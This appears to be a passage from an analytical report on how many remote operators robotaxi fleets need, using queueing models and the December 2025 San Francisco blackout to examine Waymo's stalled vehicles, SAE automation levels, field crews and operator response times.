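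A simpler rule, square-root staffing, gives nearly the same answer on an ordinary day. A company adds a reserve to the offered load in proportion to the load's square root, because that is the standard deviation of the number of operators that independent requests would occupy. In the example, the load is 6.7 and its square root is 2.6, so ten operators cover the load plus a reserve of about 1.3 times the square root. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, extend the rule to remote support centres but warn that such approximations become less reliable when requests are rare.

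With the same multiplier of 1.3, a load of 67 requires about 77 operators and a load of 667 requires about 700. The reserve shrinks from 50% of the load to 16% and then to 5%. This smaller relative reserve is one reason a large company can give each operator more vehicles than a small one.

The smaller proportional margin also leaves the large company more exposed to a shared cause. Ten operators with a load of 6.7 reach saturation when requests rise by 50%, while 700 operators with a load of 667 reach it when requests rise by only 5%. The larger company has more spare operators, 33 against about three, but they are meant to cover chance fluctuations, and a blackout that raises requests from a large part of the fleet will use them up quickly.

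### What the staffing studies assume

These calculations all depend on the request rate, and published figures for it differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Goodall's estimate uses one request per 397 hours of operation, the rate at which Waymo's test vehicles disengaged (stopped driving themselves) in California in 2018. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a report that Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, or every 10 to 20 minutes at 15 mph.

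Much of the difference probably comes from what people counted. A vehicle can ask a remote operator a question without disengaging, so remote requests can be far more common than disengagements. Daw and colleagues based their urban estimates on Cruise's 2018 rate of one disengagement per 5,205 miles. The remote interventions at Cruise that Hickert and colleagues cite were 1,000 to 2,000 times as frequent, although the comparison is rough because the two figures are several years apart. Staffing estimates based on disengagements are still likely to be much too low for a service that works as Cruise's did.

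When vehicles seldom request help, the number of operators needed looks manageable. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) presents a model for staffing large fleets. The 2024 paper cites Goodall's earlier estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each request took five minutes. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at an average moment. If all of them needed a remote driver at once, there would be nearly eight vehicles for every operator in the country, including those off duty.

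Goodall considered a government shutting down a city's automated traffic, for instance by jamming wireless signals or marking roads as closed on digital maps. He also assumed that an operator would have to drive each vehicle, which takes much longer than confirming a decision. A blackout like San Francisco's is less severe, and each request takes less of an operator's time. His comparison is still useful because it contrasts the same operators' workload on an ordinary day with their workload on a day when every vehicle needs help.

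Hickert and colleagues studied requests in more detail for one manoeuvre, merging on a motorway. They simulated 24 hours of traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties, using sensor data from Wednesday 1 August 2018. A remote supervisor watched a merge only if the automated vehicle and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds.

In Los Angeles County, with a quarter of the traffic automated and no communication between vehicles, merges occupied 8.1 supervisors on average and 32 at the peak. When the automated share tripled, the average tripled to 24.2, but the peak only about doubled, to 67. One supervisor per vehicle would have required more than 15,000 people at the peak. Hickert and colleagues also found that a single team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and that the reduction was larger when they required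 higher reliability.

This is good evidence for sharing operators on a normal weekday, but much weaker evidence about a blackout, because the reliability estimates treat merges as independent and Hickert and colleagues left days with unusual traffic to later work. They also used a loss formula, which assumes that if every supervisor is busy, a vehicle merges unsupervised and leaves the system. That suits a merge, which is over in seconds. But a robotaxi at a dark signal may stay put and wait in the queue, which can create a backlog that the formula leaves out.

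Daw and colleagues come closer to the blackout problem because requests in their model arrive in batches. A batch forms when one vehicle approaches an uncertain situation. A computer simulates many ways the next few seconds could go and sends each version to a different person, so the vehicle has human answers ready for whatever happens. One vehicle can therefore create hundreds of tasks at once.

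In one calculation, the number of operators needed grows in direct proportion to the size of the batches of requests, but more slowly than their frequency. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis, for example, but needs only 1.8 times as many operators for batches of the same size. If the batches double in size, both cities need twice as many operators.

If requests from the fleet of 800 came in batches of 50, roughly one batch every four minutes, the average load would still be 6.7. But the standard deviation of the number of operators at work would rise from 2.6 to 13, assuming enough operators were always available. A company that looked only at the total number of requests per hour would see no change. Daw and colleagues conclude that anyone who staffs for batches as if they were a higher rate of single requests will always have too few people.

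In a blackout, the batch consists of requests from many vehicles instead of many versions of one vehicle's request. Daw and colleagues don't model this case, but they suggest that their result may extend to requests that arrive in quick succession. If it does, a company that doubles its fleet in one city doubles the batch that a blackout there can produce, without the usual economy of scale in handling it. That would make it harder for Waymo to use fewer operators per vehicle as it grows, as it expects to, unless better software prevents most of the requests.

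Other studies deal with remote driving, which needs far more people. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that 0.6 remote drivers per truck were enough to complete every tour with almost no queue. At that ratio, 800 vehicles would need 480 people. In *Human in the Loop Automation*, Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025) modeled ride-hailing with fewer remote drivers than vehicles, and let the length of a job depend on the state of the system. Erlang C doesn't allow for this dependence, which would be useful in modeling a blackout, when answers may become slower as the streets fill up.

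### The same fleet in a blackout

Now suppose the traffic signals fail and each of the 800 vehicles has a question after every 6 minutes of driving, ten times as often as before. At first they send 133 requests a minute, but the ten operators can answer only 20. The offered load is 67 operators, so Erlang C no longer applies. The queue grows, but not without limit, because vehicles waiting for an answer don't send new requests.

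The queue can't grow forever, because a vehicle waiting at one dark signal isn't approaching the next one and so sends no new requests. The queue stops growing when the vehicles still moving send requests only as fast as the operators can answer them, which is 20 a minute. Each moving vehicle sends one request every 6 minutes, so this happens when 20 × 6 = 120 vehicles are moving.

The other 680 are standing still, 10 of them being helped by operators and 670 waiting. Since the operators answer 20 requests a minute, each vehicle waits 670 ÷ 20 = 33.5 minutes. It then drives for 6 minutes on average before it joins the queue again. This is the textbook machine-repair problem, named after factories where a few mechanics look after many machines and a broken machine can't break down again until it is fixed.

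The fleet gets into this state quickly. If *D* is the number of vehicles driving, *D*/6 of them stop each minute and 20 set off again. Starting from 800, this gives

$$D(t)=120+680\,e^{-t/6}$$

where *t* is the time in minutes since the signals failed. After 5 minutes about 375 vehicles are waiting, after 10 minutes about 540 and after 20 minutes about 645. A manager who takes ten minutes to recognise the problem and suspend the service has therefore acted after four-fifths of the queue has formed. Utilisation would not reveal how bad things are either, since it reaches 100% almost immediately and stays there while the queue grows from ten vehicles to more than 600.

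When the signals come back, each vehicle again has a question only once per 60 minutes of driving. With no new requests at all, the operators would need 33.5 minutes to answer the 670 that are waiting. But the vehicles they release start sending ordinary requests again. At the start, the queue shrinks by 18 vehicles a minute, and by the end only by about 7. If *S* is the number of vehicles standing still, then

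$$S(t)=1080\,e^{-t/60}-400$$

with *t* now counted from the moment the signals return. *S* falls to 10, which means that nobody is waiting, after 58 minutes. So the disruption lasts about an hour longer than the blackout.

That hour applies only if every waiting vehicle still needs an answer after the signals are working. A well-designed vehicle would presumably detect the green light and cancel its request, and most of the queue would then disappear within a few minutes.

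The calculation also assumes that no vehicle proceeds during the blackout until an operator answers its request. Waymo wrote in its filing to the utilities commission that its vehicles wait at a dark signal until an operator has dealt with the request, which supports the assumption. But the company also told Senator Markey that vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies. If a gap in traffic let each waiting vehicle proceed after five minutes on average, the queue would settle at about 305 vehicles instead of 670, and the mean wait would drop from 33.5 minutes to less than 4.

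This fleet would need about 70 operators to keep waits short. If no vehicle had to wait, each would alternate between 6 minutes of driving and half a minute with an operator. It would spend 0.5 ÷ 6.5, or one-thirteenth, of its time with an operator, so the 800 vehicles would occupy about 62 operators on average. The number of occupied operators varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and adding one standard deviation to the average gives about 70. With 70 operators, a little under a fifth of the requests would still wait, for about three seconds each.

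| Operators | Vehicles driving | Vehicles waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 670 | 33.5 minutes |
| 20 | 240 | 540 | 13.5 minutes |
| 40 | 480 | 280 | 3.5 minutes |
| 70 | 737 | About 1 | About half a second |

Doubling the operators from 10 to 20 cuts the wait by more than half but reduces the number of waiting vehicles by only a fifth. Passengers would notice the shorter wait, but the remaining vehicles might still block a street enough that a bus driver would see no improvement. The company would need seven times its ordinary staff within the first few minutes to prevent the queue, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary evening.

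The model understates the backlog by leaving out vehicles that block each other. But it also keeps all 800 vehicles on the road, which overstates the backlog, because a company that noticed the problem would send some of them to park.

### Testing the San Francisco counts

Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times between noon and 11 PM on 20 December 2025. This is the closest public figure to a count of requests for that day. Answers to requests slowed at about 5 PM, and Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

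On the most extreme assumption about timing, all 1,593 stops fell within those 55 minutes. If each came with one request, operators would have received 29 requests a minute. Waymo later put the number of operators on duty at 70, who could answer 140 requests a minute at an invented 30 seconds each. The stops would have kept only about 15 of them busy, so the published counts alone do not show that operators were overloaded. Ordinary requests from another 1,000 vehicles in other cities, at one per vehicle per hour of driving, would occupy about 8 more operators.

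Yet Waymo itself says that requests rose markedly and answers took longer than usual. Some of the numbers in this estimate must therefore be wrong. The table shows how far each would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the operators fell behind:

| Quantity | Assumed value | Value at saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per recorded stop | 1 | 4.8 |
| Answer time | 30 seconds | 145 seconds |
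| Operators available | 70 | 14 |

Vehicles almost certainly sent more requests than the recorded stops suggest. A vehicle that got its answer after 90 seconds sent a request but logged no stop. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, about 4.4 for every recorded stop. If they had sent a request at every crossing, and all the crossings had fallen within the 55 minutes, requests would have come close to the limit of 140 a minute. Both conditions are unrealistic, though a vehicle may have sent more than one request at the same junction.

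Answers may well have taken longer than 30 seconds. At a dark junction full of hesitating drivers, an operator may have to watch several cars go through before knowing whose turn it is. An average of 145 seconds seems long for a yes-or-no question, but not for one where the operator ends up drawing a path around a jam.

Fewer than 70 operators were probably available. At the February 2026 ratio of operators to vehicles, Waymo's roughly 2,500 vehicles in December would have had 58 operators. The senior staff among them had plenty of other work that evening, and others may not have been certified for this type of request.

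Slow mobile connections would have reduced the operator pool's capacity only if operators had to wait for video to load. If the delay affected only messages to and from the vehicle, the vehicle waited longer, but the operator was free to take the next request. Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that network delays vary between companies, which appear to decide for themselves how much delay is unsafe.

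Smaller errors in several of these numbers would also be enough to saturate the operators. If each stop produced two requests, each answer took one minute and 50 operators were available, 58 requests would arrive each minute and the operators could answer 50. These values are all plausible, but they produce saturation only if the stops fell within the 55 minutes. Many probably didn't, since reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 PM. If the same stops were spread evenly from 5 to 11 PM, there would be only 4.4 stops a minute.

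The low count of stops suggests that the operators were not two minutes behind for the full 55 minutes. With 70 operators and 30-second answers, a request waits two minutes only if about 280 others are ahead of it. If the backlog had stayed that large for 55 minutes, the operators would have answered 7,700 requests, nearly all from vehicles that had been standing for more than two minutes. Even if some of those vehicles were in other cities, Waymo should have recorded several thousand stops in San Francisco. It recorded 1,593 in eleven hours, and all 70 operators together could answer that many requests in about 11 minutes.

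So the evidence does not fit well with a large pool working at normal speed under a flood of requests, unless the flood was very short. It fits better with a pool answering far fewer than 140 requests a minute. For comparison, the invented fleet with ten operators would log roughly 1,770 stops in 55 minutes, with 1,100 dealt with and about 670 still waiting. Waymo need not have had ten operators on duty, because fifty operators who each needed two and a half minutes per request would have answered the same number.

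The right fix for Waymo depends on what caused the delays. If too many vehicles were asking for help, better software for handling dark signals would solve most of the problem. If the operators were slow, or if few of them could take these requests, the next event that confuses many vehicles could cause the same delays even when every traffic signal is working.

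## What vehicles do while they wait

A long queue of unanswered questions does little harm if the waiting vehicles are out of the way. A city would hardly notice 600 robotaxis standing in parking spaces, while a dozen standing in junctions can hold up buses and fire engines. The damage depends on what each vehicle does between asking and getting an answer:

| What the vehicle does | What it needs | What it costs other road users |
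|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving slowly | Enough understanding of the scene to drive safely without the answer | Slower traffic |
| Pulls over | Free space at the roadside and a safe way into it | A parking space, or part of a bus stop or cycle lane |
| Stops in its lane | Working brakes | The lane, until the vehicle moves |
| Stops in the junction | Working brakes | Up to four approaches at once |

Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that any automated machine that relies on human help needs a "safe holding pattern" until the help comes, and asks what happens if the machine cannot stay safe for that long. A car in city traffic has no way to wait that is as harmless as an aircraft circling.

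Moving slowly disrupts traffic least, but a vehicle that is unsure whether to cross a junction with no working signals cannot creep across it while waiting for permission. It could slow down earlier, so that the operator's answer arrives before it reaches the stop line, or turn into another street, though in a large blackout that street probably leads to another dark signal. Waymo's tool for moving a vehicle out of a lane at 2 mph doesn't help when operators are busy, because an operator has to prompt the movement.

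Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles typically pull over if they cannot communicate with an operator in time. His office pointed out that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without the operator's guidance. There may also be no free kerb on a busy shopping street. The senator's report describes pulling over as a response to a broken or slow connection, so vehicles might not do it when the connection is good but there is a long queue for an operator.

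A vehicle can always stop in its lane, but a queue builds quickly behind it. Suppose a lane carries 300 vehicles an hour (an invented figure) and nobody can get around the stopped vehicle. After ten minutes, 50 vehicles are waiting. At 7 metres each, they form a line of 350 metres, which would usually reach back through the previous junction. If the vehicle stops in the middle of a junction and blocks four such lanes, it holds up 200 vehicles in the same ten minutes.

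Fortune reported that some Waymo vehicles in San Francisco stopped before unlit traffic signals, while others stopped in the middle of the junction, where drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five at the junction outside his home. Waymo has not explained why some stopped in the junction. Their software's confidence may have dropped halfway across, or traffic may have blocked their exit.

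### Does a vehicle that merely waits qualify as level 4?

Engineers and regulators describe automated vehicles by the levels from 0 to 5 defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as SAE J3016. At both level 3 and level 4, the automated driving system does all the driving. The levels differ in what happens when the system cannot go on. A level 3 system can ask a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds to give that person time. A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Companies present their driverless taxis as level 4.

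Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, questioned the level 4 label before the blackout. He wrote in 2025 that he did not know what Waymo's system does while it waits for remote assistance. He considered level 4 correct if the system keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but level 3 arguably the better description if it just pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not". *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* repeated his argument on 21 December 2025, the day after the blackout, because vehicles had appeared to pause in this way.

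Waymo has since confirmed in its filing to the utilities commission that some vehicles stood at dark junctions while they waited for an operator. By Smith's reasoning, those vehicles relied on a person to get them out of traffic, which a level 4 vehicle should be able to do without help.

J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". According to a note in the standard, a level 4 vehicle may stop within its current travel path. A vehicle that stops in the middle of a lane can therefore meet the definition, however many people it holds up. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should add a minimum that a stop must satisfy to qualify.

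It is also doubtful whether a waiting vehicle is in a minimal risk condition, because it hasn't ended its trip and is meant to drive on as soon as someone answers. J3016 defines remote assistance separately, but that definition doesn't cover where the vehicle should wait for an answer. A robotaxi can therefore stand at a junction for twenty minutes without its company having to decide whether the trip is over.

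In Waymo's defense, its vehicles ask questions out of caution, and a delay is usually better than a collision. Waymo says that operators usually answer promptly, and nearly all the long stops during the blackout ended without anyone coming to the vehicle. A Waymo representative told the utilities commission that stalled vehicles had obstructed first responders in only a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Human drivers also stop at dark signals, as the law requires.

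This defence works for a wait of a few seconds. Every driver pauses at a four-way stop, and nobody behind could tell a robotaxi waiting for an operator from one waiting for its turn. But a ten-minute wait fails Smith's test, which is whether a human driver would pause like this. The same software can therefore pass on an ordinary day and fail in a blackout, depending only on how many other vehicles need an operator at the same time.

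J3016 assigns levels by how a company designed the system rather than how it performs, so slow answers would not turn a level 4 vehicle into a level 3 one. The level depends on whether the design includes something better than standing still when no answer comes. Waymo seems not to have planned for that on a large scale. *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026) notes that the company had designed for the failure of individual signals. A federal advisory committee had warned in December 2024 that driverless vehicles might stop in hazardous places if a power cut or heavy phone use slowed communication with their human advisors.

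Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* goes further than Smith by suggesting that a vehicle may drop to level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help, then return to level 4. At level 2, a human is the driver and the software only assists. Waymo would reject this, since it maintains that the automated driving system remains the driver throughout. Smith's version is easier to defend because it depends on what the vehicle observably does in traffic rather than on how much influence the operator's answer has.

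SAE International and ISO, the international standards body, are revising *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The project entry for the new edition gives a start date of 8 August 2023 and a planned number that includes "CD", the abbreviation for a committee draft. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the 2021 ISO/SAE edition as current but under review, so the permissive note about stopping in the travel path still seems to apply. Smith reported that "minimal risk condition" may become "mitigated risk condition", and called the change unfortunate. He didn't explain why in that post, but the new term would presumably fit almost any stop, since even a bad one mitigates some risk.

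### How waiting makes more work

A vehicle that waits in traffic creates more work, some of it for the same operators. The number of requests therefore depends on more than the streets and the size of the fleet, the only factors considered so far.

A waiting vehicle can block the one behind it, and there is good evidence that robotaxis got in each other's way. In pictures of the blackout, Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others. A quarter of the 42 incidents that SFMTA found in the city's records involved more than one driverless vehicle, and Waymo mentions waiting behind another stationary vehicle as one possible reason for the stops it counted.

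It is less certain whether the vehicle behind then sends its own request. If its software only waits for the vehicle ahead to move, it sends nothing. But after five minutes the vehicle ahead is hard to distinguish from a broken-down car, and operators handle questions about how to get around broken-down cars. An operator who helps the rear vehicle first may achieve nothing, because the vehicle ahead is still in its way. Smith thinks the company might have to free vehicles in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each one separately.

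A vehicle can also request clarification when an operator's advice does not match what the vehicle detects, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, which defends Waymo's system. This precaution is sensible, but it requires a second answer. If one answer in five leads to another request, each problem takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 answers on average, so ten operators who can together answer 20 requests a minute solve only 16 problems a minute. A request that expires and returns to the queue would also add work if an operator had already begun to look at it.

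The companies do not publish how often vehicles repeat a request. Smith speculated after the blackout that Waymo's vehicles might have rejected all of the operators' recommendations, but Waymo's own explanation was the number of requests. He also suspected that Waymo had a poor system for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are too many, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Such a system could make delays escalate beyond what a shortage of operators alone would cause. Smith had no inside knowledge of Waymo's software.

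People in and around the vehicle need attention too. When Waymo's software detects that a trip has been interrupted, its Rider Support team contacts the passengers, who can also call the team through the car's screen or the app. Any occupied vehicle that stops for long enough may therefore require a conversation with passengers, even if its request to an operator is still waiting. The long hold times on the hotline for first responders show that the extra work also reached other staff, but they don't show that it slowed the operators who were answering vehicles.

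### Field crews as a second queue

Some vehicles cannot leave even with a remote operator's help, because something has broken or the vehicle rejects every route out. Someone then has to go there and drive or tow it away. Vehicles waiting for this form a second queue, which moves far more slowly than the queue for remote operators.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crew needs half an hour per vehicle, including the drive. Ten crews can then clear 20 vehicles an hour, while ten operators who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 1,200 requests an hour. If more than one request in 60 needs a crew, the crews fall behind before the operators do. At that rate, retrieving the roughly 60 vehicles that Waymo retrieved during the blackout would have taken five crews six hours without a break.

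Crews may take longer than half an hour in a blackout, because they have to drive through the traffic too. Each vehicle that blocks a street delays the next crew, which leaves another vehicle in place for longer. This is an inference, because Waymo hasn't published its crews' travel times. It is consistent with the case of the delayed ambulance, in which city staff were still asking, 27 minutes after their first call, when a crew would arrive.

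Sending a crew doesn't help much if the crew can't work with the operator. Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* describes an earlier case. Smith was surprised that nobody had commanded the vehicle to stay put so that roadside staff could take over, and he saw poor coordination between the vehicle, the operator and the people on the ground.

When crews are late, firefighters and police officers move the vehicle. According to SFMTA, firefighters may first try hand signals. If these fail, they try to reach the company through the vehicle's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's representative cannot move the vehicle remotely, the company may release it so that the firefighters can drive it away. Smith points out that bulky gloves may prevent a firefighter from using a phone and that noise may drown out the speaker, so he wants first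 responders to have access to manual controls.

First responders most often have to move stopped vehicles when they are busiest. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 AM on the day of the blackout, compared with an average of 507. City supervisors objected to having emergency staff serve as roadside assistance. According to Futurism, Waymo replied that first responders had asked for the ability to move its vehicles, and that it wants to limit the use of this feature and have vehicles leave the lane by themselves when they can.

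A single stopped vehicle can matter even without a large emergency. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route.

### Why an overload can outlast its cause

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in data centres. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a metastable failure as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the original cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues (2021) and Huang and colleagues (2022) wrote the founding papers. As *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises them, such a failure needs a trigger, such as a surge of traffic, and a sustaining effect that keeps the overload going afterwards. The 2022 paper examined 22 cases at 11 organisations, including Amazon and Google. In more than half, the sustaining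 effect was computers resending unanswered requests.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a server that can process 35 requests per time step. Its clients normally send 30, so the server keeps up, but each client repeats any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The server recovered after a short surge, but after a longer one the backlog kept growing even though the number of new requests had returned to normal.

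With these numbers, the turning point is a backlog of about 140 requests, at which a new request waits 140 ÷ 35 = 4 steps. If the surge leaves a backlog well below 140, clients get their answers before they repeat their requests, and the backlog shrinks by 5 per step. If it leaves a backlog well above 140, nearly every request arrives at least twice, so the server receives 60 or more requests per step instead of 30 and wastes much of its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.

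Real increases can be smaller. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a load test of software for running AI language models, in which repeated requests raised the load by 35%. An increase of that size would still overload any system that normally runs above about three-quarters of its capacity.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the failure comes from the order in which the server handles requests, and that overload is only a symptom. In their simulation, the failure disappears if the server handles original requests before repeats, or if clients wait longer before each new attempt.

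A metastable failure is less likely in a fleet of vehicles than in this server. Each request comes from one vehicle, so the software can recognise a repeat and replace the old request with it. More importantly, waiting vehicles send no new requests. This is why the queue in the invented fleet of 800 vehicles and ten operators levelled off at 670 and cleared within an hour after the signals returned. That is a long after-effect, but it isn't a metastable failure because nothing keeps the queue going.

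Stopped vehicles that block streets could keep the queue from shrinking even after the signals return. At that point, 120 of the 800 vehicles are moving and the operators are answering 20 requests a minute. If the stopped vehicles obstruct traffic so much that each moving vehicle still needs help every six minutes, the 120 vehicles send 20 new requests a minute, as many as the operators answer. With clear streets, each vehicle would need help only once an hour, and the operators could easily keep up with the whole fleet. The same fleet, with the same signals and operators, could therefore settle into either of two stable states, depending on whether it had recently been through a blackout.

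This would be a true metastable failure, but it could happen only if many of the blocked vehicles behind sent requests of their own instead of just waiting, and other drivers could not clear the surrounding junctions.

A fleet that got into this state would be harder to rescue than a data centre. Engineers often end a metastable failure by restarting the system or cutting off its communication. A server can also discard requests, which leaves its users with an error message, but if a company discards a vehicle's request, the vehicle remains stopped in the road.

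Nobody has documented a metastable failure in a fleet of driverless vehicles. In San Francisco, complaints to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, but this doesn't establish a metastable failure because the original cause remained: the power was still out in much of the city. A better test would be how long vehicles remained stuck in streets where the signals were working again. The utilities commission could probably check this, because Waymo files confidential reports with it that, according to the city, would show where the stops happened and how long they lasted.

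## How fast and how well one operator can answer

The calculations so far have used an invented answer time of 30 seconds. Laboratory experiments suggest that this is about right for a simple question, perhaps a little long for a trained operator, and too short when the operator has to plan a path.

### From the alert to the answer

Wolf and Diermeyer knew of no published description of a remote session, so for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) they asked nine experts to lay out the steps. In remote assistance, the operator notices the alert, connects to the vehicle, assesses the scene, plans a path, confirms it and watches the vehicle follow it. Answering a confirmation request is a shorter process because the vehicle has already made the plan and the operator only has to judge it.

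To judge a scene, a remote operator needs what psychologists call situation awareness. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes its three levels: perceiving what is relevant in the scene, understanding how those things relate, and predicting what they will do next. Each level depends on the one before it. A driver who reaches a dark junction has been watching the street for the past minute, while a remote operator sees the scene for the first time, on a screen and with a slight delay.

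The experiment in the same work had 34 participants, all with technical degrees, at a workstation with several screens. They took 6 to 7.5 seconds on average to accept an alert, even though they were waiting for one. A company can shorten this step by assigning each request to a free operator automatically, as Waymo does.

Drivers inside a car react faster than remote operators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments in which a car asks its driver to take over, reports an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with individual studies ranging from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. But takeover time alone is a poor measure of safety because a driver can take the wheel before understanding what is happening, according to research cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026).

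It is less clear which information an operator needs. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people solve six filmed traffic situations. All of them rated the front camera's relevance 7 out of 7, while the map got 1.7. The experts in Wolf and Diermeyer's study considered maps and route information more important for remote assistance than for remote driving. Both results make sense, since a map helps an operator find a way around a closed road but is little help in judging whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

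After answering, the operator may watch to see whether the vehicle moves. None of these experiments timed that step separately. If an answer takes 25 seconds and watching takes another 5, watching adds a fifth to the operator's workload, so it is tempting to skip when many vehicles are waiting.

### Measured times

The table gives mean times for handling one request, newest experiment first. The times reported by Nick and colleagues, and those for the 34 participants with technical degrees, start when the person accepted the request.

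| Experiment | Participants | Task | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick and colleagues | 18 | Classify an obstacle with one of three buttons | 28 seconds |
| | | Draw a path | 34 seconds |
| | | Set waypoints for the vehicle to follow | 36 seconds |
| Wolf and Diermeyer | 36 | Guide a vehicle about 50 metres by clicking on the road | 77 and 65 seconds with two displays |
| *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* | 34 | Clear the vehicle to proceed | 33 seconds |
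| | | Choose another route | 46 seconds |
| | | Set waypoints around a parked vehicle | 51 seconds |

The scenario closest to a confirmation request is clearing a vehicle to proceed. The vehicle had stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, and the participant had to decide whether it could go on. The length of the video clips added to the measured times, so the decision itself probably took less than 33 seconds.

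Participants in Nick and colleagues' experiment got faster over the 18 trials, partly because they saw the same six situations three times. The differences between the three input methods were not statistically significant. Wolf and Diermeyer's participants always used the faster display second, so practice may explain some of its advantage.

A professional who answers such questions every day should be quicker than these volunteers, but the volunteers were fresh and their mistakes had no consequences. For a trained operator, 10 to 30 seconds for a yes-or-no question and 30 to 60 seconds for a path seem plausible, but these ranges are a judgement based on small studies of beginners.

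With Wolf and Diermeyer's faster display, the median time was 41 seconds, but a few people took so long that the mean was 65 seconds. Because offered load depends on the mean, a company that staffed for the median would have about 36% too few operators, even before adding a reserve.

Real operators also have tasks that no laboratory experiment includes. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo vehicle hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, a remote operator called 911 and later gave the vehicle directions to the kerb. If, for example, 99 requests take 20 seconds each and one collision takes 20 minutes, the collision accounts for 38% of the work and raises the mean from 20 to 32 seconds. Waymo's separate team for collisions keeps some of this work away from the operators who answer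 ordinary questions.

In remote driving, how long an operator takes also depends on the controls. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024) compared ways of controlling a miniature vehicle remotely. Participants preferred to enter the path and the speed separately with a mouse or touchscreen, but were slower that way than with a steering wheel.

### Fan-out

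Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can serve the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the measure in 2003, and Jacob Crandall and colleagues developed it further. It depends on the neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then spends on it:

$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

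While one robot works alone, the operator has time for NT/IT interactions with other robots. Adding the first robot gives a fan-out of NT/IT + 1. In the invented fleet from the earlier calculations, each vehicle needs 30 seconds of help after every 60 minutes of driving, so the fan-out is 3,600 ÷ 30 + 1 = 121 vehicles. In the blackout, each vehicle needs help after 6 minutes, and the fan-out drops to 360 ÷ 30 + 1 = 13.

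These numbers are too high, because the formula works only if the vehicles take turns perfectly, each asking for help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Real requests come at random. The machine-repair model gives the waits for one operator who looks after a fixed group of vehicles during the blackout:

| Vehicles | Operator's utilisation | Mean wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
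| 5 | 37% | 11 seconds |
| 8 | 58% | 26 seconds |
| 10 | 70% | 40 seconds |
| 13 | 85% | 72 seconds |

With the 13 vehicles that the formula allows, a vehicle waits more than twice as long as the help itself takes.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a study of drone supervision. They added the wait time (WT) to the interaction time:

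$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

With a wait of 26 seconds, this gives 360 ÷ 56 + 1, or between 7 and 8 vehicles instead of 13. Cummings and Mitchell distinguished three kinds of waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone, needs time to catch up on its situation, or has not noticed that it needs help. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the main cause. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

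Those percentages probably don't apply to robotaxis. A robotaxi sends an alert, so an operator is less likely to overlook it, and companies pool their operators, which shortens the queue. But the formula leaves out a drawback of pooling, which is that a robotaxi operator usually gets an unfamiliar vehicle on an unfamiliar street, while a drone operator returns to a drone whose mission they already know.

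### Too busy and not busy enough

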